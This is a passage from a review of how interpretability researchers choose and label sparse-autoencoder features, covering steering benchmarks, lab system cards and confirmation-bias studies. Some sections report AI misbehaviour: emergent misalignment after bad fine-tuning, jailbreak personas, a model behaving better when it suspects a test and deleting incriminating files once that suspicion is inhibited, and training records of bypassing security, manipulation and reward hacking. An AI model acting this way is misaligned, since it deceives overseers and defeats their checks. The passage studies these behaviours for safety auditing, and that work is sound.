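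Adding more of the top-ranked features helped at first, but results then levelled off or got worse. The researchers also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random ones from a wider range of ranks. Some of the 32 resulting sets beat the original top 100, but that alone is weak evidence, since the best of 32 attempts may win by luck.

Their explanation is that when an SAE splits a concept into several similar features, some of them can rank low even though they would steer well. Their method starts with a highly ranked feature and adds the features closest to it in direction, giving less weight to less similar ones. It repeats this down the ranking until the set is full. Across two models, three tasks and four scores, the method had a higher success rate in all 24 comparisons. The median gain was just over one percentage point, and the largest was 4.5 points.

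These gains are small but consistent. They matter for curation because a reader who judges features one at a time may miss part of a concept that is split across several, as with the "social security" neurons. Liu and colleagues regrouped split features using only the geometry of the SAE, though people could also do this by reading the features.

### One feature at different strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that the result can depend on the strength chosen. They examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model about its identity while steering with the feature, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

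| Steering coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

At +500, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher and claimed to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, it repeated itself in the same style. This suggests that the feature does not simply produce disclaimers, because amplifying it should then have kept the disclaimer rate high.

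Steering at +500 may have degraded the model's answers as well as changing their voice. A standard check for repeated words found no faulty answers, but a stricter check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary passed only 12 of the 96, compared with 89 without steering.

In a clearer example from Gemma-2-2B, suppressing a similar feature at −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of answers passed the stricter check. Many answers must have contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, so the label described only part of what the feature did.

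Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent change of this kind. Their study shows that a label can fail at a different steering strength, but it doesn't show that this is common. A curator can catch such failures by reading steered texts at several strengths, including negative ones.

### Off-target effects on social bias

Steering a feature can have the effect its label suggests and also an unexpected one. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. These 29 had automatic labels and seemed related to social bias or political views. The researchers steered with each feature and measured nine kinds of social bias, answers on abortion and immigration, and general knowledge. General knowledge scores stayed roughly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply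 beyond that range.

Within the range, some labels matched their features' effects. Turning up a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature labelled as about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The pro-life feature didn't appear to fire on texts about immigration, so reading its activating examples would not have revealed this effect.

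Amplifying a "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Readers can't tell from a label like this whether amplifying the feature will increase or reduce bias, because the label only names a topic. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories. The researchers noticed these two after testing 29 features, so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

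Anthropic didn't steer with features outside the chosen topics, so it isn't clear how much of each effect was specific to the feature. In preliminary tests, prompting had similar off-target effects, so they may not be unique to SAE features.

### Why ablating one feature can show nothing

Labels and activations are unreliable guides, but automatically ablating each feature and ranking features by the effect can also fail when several do the same job. Suppose features A, B and C each supply two units of a signal, and the model needs two units to write a sensible recipe. Ablating any one feature leaves four units, so the recipe is unaffected. Each feature therefore gets an effect of zero, although ablating all three would ruin the recipe.

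Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an apparent case of damage that occurs only when features are suppressed together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder) at −500 did not disturb unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three at once, some recipes kept their layout but contained meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

They also steered with random directions that changed the model's activations by about the same amount, to check whether any edit of this size would do the same damage. Ma and colleagues did not include this control when they steered reasoning features.

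| Edit | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| Three features together, at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions of similar size | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, at −500 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions and the other sets of features also damaged the text, but they rarely or never produced this particular failure. The comparison with a single feature is less certain, because the confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount of each direction, which is harsher than ablation because it can push a feature's activation below zero. They did not test the change of voice against random directions.

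The three features point in different directions, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so a program that looks for near-duplicates would not have grouped them. Since testing every combination is impractical, one alternative is to suppress a whole group and then restore one feature at a time. If restoring any single feature repairs the output, the features can substitute for each other.

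In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) report how ranking features by single ablations can fail. They wanted to make language models with about 7 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions more accurately and with better calibrated confidence. They selected 300 SAE features by how often they fired and how well they correlated with correct answers, then ablated them one at a time. Each ablation changed the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, by about 0.01 percentage points on average.

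They then steered with sets of 50 to 300 of the features that had seemed most useful, but neither accuracy nor calibration improved. Steering with the top 128 features lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised the calibration error by 0.14. One of their test sets has 2,800 questions, and a 0.12-point change on it would be about three questions.

Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread over many parts of the model. But single features would have equally small effects if they could replace each other or had nothing to do with correctness. With effects this small, the ranking of features may also be mostly noise. CORAL improved accuracy considerably with a probe that reads all the activations together, but it uses the probe to adjust the model's answer probabilities directly, so its success doesn't show that better features would have steered the model.

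### What people contributed

None of these studies compares the results when people and a program choose features from the same candidates. Wu, Arad, Liu, Miao and their colleagues all selected features automatically. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their program by hand, but the program then chose every feature. Anthropic's researchers picked a topic and examined features related to it, but didn't test their choices against any others.

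People played a larger part in *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents itself and the characters it plays. For each feature, a language model compared 72 steered texts with 36 unsteered ones and described the most consistent change. The researchers kept features with a reliable effect, then read each description and assigned a label. The labels therefore depend on how steering a feature changes the text rather than on what activates it. However, the study did not compare these labels with automatic ones on a new steering task, so it can't show what the manual reading added.

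The improvements in steering so far therefore come from better automatic criteria, and the value of human choice remains untested. AxBench could supply most of what is needed to test it. For each concept, a program would list ten candidate features. A person would choose one after reading each candidate's activating examples and promoted tokens, without seeing any scores. Researchers would compare that choice with the program's first choice, the candidate with the highest output score and a random one of the ten. Every method would have to attempt every concept, so none could improve its results by skipping difficult ones.

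## Laboratory reports on real models

Companies that build language models also use SAE features to study their own models, which are much larger than those in the steering benchmarks. In this work, people often do choose which features to test. However, the researchers usually want to learn about the model, not measure how well they chose the features, so readers have to look closely at the reports to see what the choices contributed.

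### Searching millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million features that did. That was too many to read, so the researchers picked a topic and searched for related features.

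In the simplest search, the researchers gave the model a single prompt, "The Golden Gate Bridge", and looked at the features that fired most strongly on "Bridge". The top feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next four fired on the word "bridge" in several languages, on phrases containing "Golden Gate", on the names of particular bridges and on landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Automatic labels let the researchers see at a glance what each feature probably meant.

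The strongest features on a prompt often reflect its punctuation or wording instead of its topic, so the researchers used several prompts on the same topic and kept only the features that fired on all of them. They often added prompts on other topics and dropped any feature that fired on those. This is contrastive selection with only a handful of texts.

In one search, Templeton and colleagues asked the model four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and removed features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and spirits, for insincere replies such as "I'm fine", and for AI that threatens humanity. They warn that these features do not show that the model has malicious goals, since it might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it is harmless. Filtering with a single question about the weather also rules out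 little, because a feature that fires on any question about feelings would remain.

The researchers trained a classifier in only one search, fitting it to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, and it led them to an "unsafe code" feature. They also looked for the nearest neighbours of features they had already found, which are the features with the most similar directions. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco.

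Another method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output, as SHIFT does. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ranked features by how much they pushed the output towards "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effects when ablated, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked 70th by activation, so a person reading down the activation list would probably never have reached it. The researchers acknowledge that they partly cherry-picked this example.

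A model may have a concept even when a search finds no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Features for rarer concepts tended to appear only in larger SAEs.

### Testing a label with new inputs

Templeton and colleagues show examples for each feature they present, taken from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. They tested some labels much further. One feature fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code, so it could have been a feature for Python, for spelling mistakes or for errors in code. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence. It fired on code that divided by zero, which contains no spelling mistake, so they labelled it "code error".

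They then steered the model by clamping the feature. At three times the feature's maximum activation, the model reported an error in correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is a good way to inspect a feature, because each new input could have shown that the current label was wrong.

The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on how well they matched the feature's label. The strongest activations matched well, and weaker ones matched less well. They chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings are weak evidence about other features. The researchers also had difficulty measuring how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present.

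Many of the steering examples use extreme settings. Clamping a "scam email" feature to ten times its maximum made the model write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. This shows that the feature's direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the feature has the same effect at normal activations. Templeton and colleagues had seen no evidence of features whose effects differed from what their activating examples suggested. Anthropic's later study of social bias found such a feature in the same model, the anti-abortion feature that also changed answers about immigration.

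For comparison, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the prompts they had used to find some of the features, using the same kind of subtraction as DiffMean. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from their top-activating examples, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. SAE features therefore seem to have an advantage when only a few prompts are available. However, the researchers could choose from many features in each search but had only one probe per set of prompts. They don't report how many features they read and rejected, so readers can't tell how much of the advantage came from having more candidates. They also state that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety.

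### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic search at OpenAI. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

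They wanted to know which features had changed to produce this behaviour. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, and they reduced the list in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the increase over nine misaligned models and kept about 1,000 of the features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a fixed strength.
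3. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers.
4. They read the top-activating examples of these ten in web text and chat transcripts, with help from descriptions written by OpenAI's o3 model.

People read the features only after the steering test, so nobody could discard a candidate because it looked irrelevant. Otherwise, some of the ten would probably have been discarded. The researchers labelled one "misc. fiction/narration" and another "first person narrative". Someone who saw only those labels would have had little reason to think either feature could make a model malicious.

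The long list of candidates also mattered. In the first step, Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they had increased, and the ten survivors ranked between 10th and 573rd. A researcher who steered with only the top 100 would have found four of the ten.

The 10th-ranked feature had the strongest effect. It fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), especially jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

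The feature sometimes gave an early warning of the behaviour. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, and it also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although all of these models scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the feature did not control every kind of bad answer. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a "sarcasm/satire" feature could increase them.

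Wang and colleagues chose the ten features by their effect on the same 44 prompts they used to report the main steering results. Some of the best ten out of 1,000 probably did well partly by luck, so the reported increases may be too high. This objection applies less to the results from steering in the opposite direction, because the researchers did not use those results to choose the features.

None of these steering results depended on human reading. The program had already found ten features that could change the behaviour, and people contributed the explanation that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies characters the model learned during its original training. Some separate evidence for this is that OpenAI models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned adopting a persona, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

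Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four publicly available models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. The features that increased were related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misaligned answers. This makes it much less likely that the result depended on GPT-4o or on OpenAI's SAE.

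*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the explanation itself. The researchers extracted persona directions before training any model to misbehave, which helps distinguish a possible cause of misalignment from a pattern that only describes the model afterwards. They also compared their interventions with random ones of the same size, and argue that this control is essential because concepts in superposition can overlap by chance.

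### The value of a planted answer

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could detect it reliably, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They contrast it with the harder task of auditing a model when the problem is unknown, and cite earlier work on that task.

The researchers tried part of the harder task by ranking features according to their change on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. In principle, someone who didn't know about the misalignment could have found them by reading all 100. But the researchers already knew which four to look for, so this does not show that an uninformed reader would have picked them out.

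Researchers can properly test interpretability work by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and having other teams investigate it without knowing what the objective is. Each team's answer is then right or wrong, whereas in an ordinary report the researchers judge their own explanation and nobody can count what they missed. Because the teams have no expected answer, they also can't choose features to fit one.

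A correct answer still doesn't show that SAE features were responsible, especially if the teams could also search the training data. Suppose the planted objective is to recommend one brand of coffee, and the training data contains hundreds of documents praising that brand. A team might notice a feature for coffee and then search the documents for "coffee". Another team might find the same documents with no help from the SAE. To separate the two contributions, the organisers would need four groups of teams:

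| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE features | Shows what questioning the model can reveal | Shows what the documents add |
| SAE features | Shows what the features add | Shows whether the features still help when the documents are available |

Each group would need several teams, because one skilled investigator could otherwise decide the result. A planted objective may also be easier to find than a real one. Researchers usually train it into the model quickly, with many similar examples, which could leave a clearer trace than a tendency that developed gradually.

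### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Companies also use features to check models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that in tests that tempted the model to misbehave, it often said it might be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because the situation looked like a test.

The researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then measured how much each feature's average activation changed between an early version and the final one, and published the ten largest increases for each of six datasets, four of which tested for misaligned behaviour. A language model wrote most of the feature labels, and people replaced some for features that interested them.

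These lists give an unusually clear view of what people chose to pursue. The four misalignment datasets have 40 entries between them, and 13 carry labels written by people. The 13 entries represent only five features, because some appear on several lists:

| Feature labelled by people | Rank on each list where it appears | Tested by inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1, 1, 3, 5 | Yes |
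| Machine-generated text | 1, 8, 9 | Yes |
| Rationalism and AI safety | 2, 9 | Yes |
| Fictional content and entities | 7 | Yes |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | 1, 4, 9 | No |

The roleplay feature had stronger statistical support than the fictional content feature, which appears on only one list. The researchers presumably left it out because its label wasn't obviously connected with recognising a test. They also left out many higher-ranked features with automatic labels, such as "word fragments and partial tokens". These choices may have been sensible, but without testing the rejected features, nobody can know whether choosing by label found the ones that mattered.

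The researchers added six more SAE features, found by what they call ad hoc methods, such as checking which features fired when the model said it was being tested. One was labelled "living in a simulation or dream". They also made four directions without the SAE by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. In one pair, one prompt described the scenario as fictional and the other as real. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions.

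In 100 scenarios where the model could act unethically, the unedited model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often it mentioned a test. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions was either zero or between 1% and 5%.

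As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did, and none produced a misaligned action. The strongest effects were therefore probably not due to the size of the disturbance alone. The control is less informative about the weakest effects, since a rate of 1% is a single scenario. It also doesn't fully cover the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not adjust those to the same size.

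Inhibition produced misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios in a test about financial crimes. The final model's rates of misaligned actions stayed below those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of the model's good behaviour.

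The comparison with random features can't rule out that a chosen direction also represents something else, such as a tendency to consider ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely because the labels and examples don't mention ethics, but that argument relies on people interpreting the labels and examples correctly, which the experiment was partly meant to test. In one scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The researchers say the edit may simply have damaged its reasoning.

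They therefore also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They had the earlier version of the model answer each of the 100 scenarios ten times. Among answers that did not mention a test, the four features from the ranked lists predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. This evidence is useful because it concerns the model's ordinary behaviour, and it suggests that the features explain only a small part of that behaviour.

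### System cards in 2026

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features as one of three practical tools for investigating the model. The others are attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle can describe an activation in words, so nobody has to choose a feature and read its examples.

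Anthropic also repeated the inhibition experiments on this model. In passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects on other tests. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Another is that suspicion is part of how it recognises misuse, so it would also be suspicious of harmful requests from real users. Mowshowitz says the second explanation should not be very hard to test.

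In April 2026, Anthropic extended the work from finished models to training with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, an automated pipeline found SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a reward by cheating), then regularly sampled records of the model's training.

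*White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, explains that the pipeline flagged records with feature activations in the 99th percentile. Some showed the model bypassing security measures or manipulating someone. In one, a feature for guilt and shame activated as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers first found which features had changed and then worked out what those features meant. Here, the researchers chose concepts first and then used features to find records worth examining. This makes some mistakes easier to catch, because a person who reads a flagged record can see whether the model broke a rule, even if the feature's label is wrong. But the pipeline can miss misbehaviour that doesn't involve any of the chosen concepts.

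Readers can also tell little from a percentile threshold about how common misbehaviour is. If the program sets the threshold using the same records it searches, it will flag about 1,000 out of every 100,000 even if the model never misbehaved. A blinded comparison with randomly chosen records would show whether the flagged ones contain more misbehaviour.

Tools that describe activations in words raise the problem of shared errors again. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, one method in the Mythos Preview analysis may invent explanations, but the researchers treat repeated mentions of a concept at different points in a text as solid evidence. Repetition makes a random mistake less likely, but it protects less well against a consistent one, such as a tendency to mention deception whenever the text is about secrets.

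Language models now do much of the labelling and some of the searching, but a pipeline with fixed rules still does less than a human investigator. An AI agent could also decide which features to read, propose an explanation and choose when to abandon it. Researchers would need to test its choices as they would a person's, including on problems where they have planted the answer.

The conclusions in these reports can also go beyond what the features show. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking reckless or destructive actions. A feature that fires on descriptions of rule-breaking would be consistent with this, but it could also fire because the text mentions a rule. Templeton and colleagues' warning about features for harmful AI applies here too. A better test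 would compare cases where the model knowingly breaks a rule with cases where it breaks the same rule without having been told about it.

### Missing comparisons

The three most detailed reports reduced their lists in different ways:

| Report | Features in the SAE | How the list was reduced | When people read the features | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Searches for chosen topics | Before steering | Probes made from the same prompts |
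| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 1,000 by change in activation, then 10 by steering | After steering | Models trained on correct answers |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Top ten for each dataset, then four by label, plus six found ad hoc | Before steering | Ten random features |

In each case, the company studied its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without access to that model's activations. The experiments by Vetter and colleagues partly make up for this for persona features, because anyone can download the models they used. Nobody outside Anthropic can check in the same way which features the company passed over in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

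The reports also show only a few features in detail. A reader who sees four convincing examples can't tell whether the researchers examined ten candidates or a thousand. Wang and colleagues give the clearest count, and the lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least name some of the features that people left out.

None of the three reports compares features chosen by people with features chosen by a program from the same list. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers could have done this with little extra work by inhibiting the features that had increased most, whatever their labels, at the same strength and on the same 100 scenarios. If inhibiting "word fragments and partial tokens" had produced as many misaligned actions as inhibiting "fake or suspicious content", the labels would have added nothing to the ranking. If it had produced none, the result would have been direct evidence that reading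 the features helped.

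## Studies of confirmation bias in judging explanations

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. Researchers who choose features by their labels usually have a hypothesis already, and it can influence what they see in the examples. In several experiments, people accepted explanations of wrong predictions or faulty models. However, most of the participants were crowd workers or data scientists, and none was judging language model units they hoped to find.

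### How a hypothesis can distort curation

One risk is selective search, in which a researcher tries only examples that fit the label. Suppose a researcher looking for a unit that represents French gives the model ten French sentences, and a unit fires on all ten. The label looks correct, but a unit that represents accented letters could also fire on all ten.

Another risk is charitable reading, or counting ambiguous examples as support for the expected explanation. If the unit fires on an English menu that lists a soufflé, a researcher who expects it to detect French may count the menu as support, but so would someone who expected it to detect food.

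The researcher may also stop at the first unit on the detector's list that looks right. Suppose the list contains no unit for French, and the researcher accepts 20% of wrong units. If each judgement is independent, the chance that the researcher accepts one of the first 20 units and wrongly concludes that the search succeeded is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

### Belief in explanations of wrong predictions

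In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often people believe an image classifier's prediction when they see an explanation of it. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, using four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that support a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training images.

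In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes, so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge. The last column of the table is the rate at which participants believed correct predictions, divided by the rate at which they believed wrong ones.

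| Explanation and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. All six ratios here are below the 1.5 of the expectant reader in the worked example at the start, who barely improved the detector's list. Judging a prediction is a different task from judging a unit, but the same calculation applies to both.

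Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias. The evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence that people believed wrong predictions, because the study had no group without explanations. The researchers left this group out because participants with neither class names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Some participants may instead tend to agree with whatever they see, or may assume that a classifier is usually right.

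In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. With GradCAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers instead asked which class the model had predicted, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time in cases where the model was wrong. Comparing the heatmaps helped participants identify the model's prediction, but not recognize when it was wrong.

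*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE got unreliable answers by asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that it showed the image patches differently from the way the models use them. HIVE also hid the activation values. These objections apply mainly to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and the heatmap studies gave similar results.

### Data scientists who explained away faults

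Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied more experienced people. They gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two popular tools that showed how much each input, such as age or occupation, contributed to a prediction.

The researchers had put four common faults into the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly that age. They asked questions designed to draw attention to each fault and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections. Four people noticed the problem with age, three noticed each of two other faults, and one noticed the fourth.

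Some participants noticed the jump at 38 and accepted it anyway. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the ages, got the same result as the tool and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test could not have exposed the fault, because it used the same altered data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tools' normal output. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. One person who saw the rearranged charts still wrote a plausible story about why education, marriage and full-time work indicated a high income.

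People who saw rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to express suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. The researchers report that more experienced participants were less likely to accept the nonsensical explanations.

This behaviour resembles charitable reading, but the participants weren't defending a hypothesis of their own. They hadn't chosen the problem or predicted which inputs would matter, and they mostly trusted what the tool showed them.

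### Whether people notice a cue that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find an accidental cue they have no reason to suspect. They trained image classifiers on data in which one class always came with either a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

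They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only a randomly chosen group about possible accidental cues. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user specifies, and influence ranking shows the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

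| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. But among participants who had TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating of each model by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people more cautious in general without making them better at telling the models apart, although a small improvement might not show up in medians on a five-point scale.

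A separate measurement shows how an explanation can seem to confirm a false suspicion. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For dog photographs with a tag, average similarity across four heatmap methods ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 when the model relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not. Someone who suspected the tag would therefore see it highlighted in both cases. Adding and removing the tag, as in the test with the horse photographs, would show whether the model relied on it.

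*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task. But a person still has to notice the evidence of a cue in an explanation, and the experiment with 200 participants suggests that people often don't.

### How far the results apply to interpretability researchers

Crowd workers are a poor substitute for people who study neural networks professionally, because they spend a few minutes on an unfamiliar task and can't run their own tests. Data scientists are a closer match. Some of the 11 people Kaur and colleagues observed were machine learning researchers, as were 30 of Adebayo and colleagues' 200 participants. But 30 is too few for reliable comparisons across so many combinations of explanation, model and warning.

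The survey of data scientists suggests that expertise may reduce the bias. But researchers also have more reason to be biased than any of these participants, because they chose the concept, spent months on the project and may have promised a result. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

The closest evidence about researchers is an admission in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024). Before their study, the researchers looked at heatmaps of the words that had influenced a language model's answers. They considered a heatmap good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves, and felt disappointed when it didn't. They call this "explanation confirmation bias", but do not report how often it led them to a wrong conclusion.

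Prior beliefs may also matter less than these studies imply. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) examined cases in which explanations misled people about a system's answers to factual questions, and attributed only about 3% to 5% of the errors to people's prior beliefs. The figure is approximate because only one person categorized the errors. Most errors occurred on the same questions whichever kind of explanation people received, which suggests that some material was misleading regardless of what they believed beforehand.

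None of these studies tests interpretability researchers on the units they select. A direct test would show researchers the same unit, but tell half of them that a detector had selected it for French and the other half that it had selected it for accented letters. If both groups usually accepted the label they were given, the difference between their judgments would measure the influence of the hypothesis, because the examples would be identical.

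### A radiology study that disclosed its manual choices

Published work seldom gives enough detail to show how a person's preferences affected the choice of units. One exception is *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), in which Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and tested whether steering could change what the reports said.

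Steering was resource-intensive, so the researchers tested only a small set of features. They began with features whose automatic descriptions predicted activations very well, with an F1 above 0.85. Early results suggested that frequently firing features were easier to steer with, so they added more of these by hand, for a total of 74. They then removed some that were unlikely to affect the output, along with features for low lung volumes, which left 67. They state that they looked for steerable features to see the best case.

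Steering worked poorly even in this favourable set. No feature changed only the intended part of the report in more than 11.3% of cases, and steering caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Because Bouzid and colleagues explain how they chose the 67 features, readers know that a typical feature would probably do worse. Without that explanation, readers might take the 67 as representative of the whole SAE.

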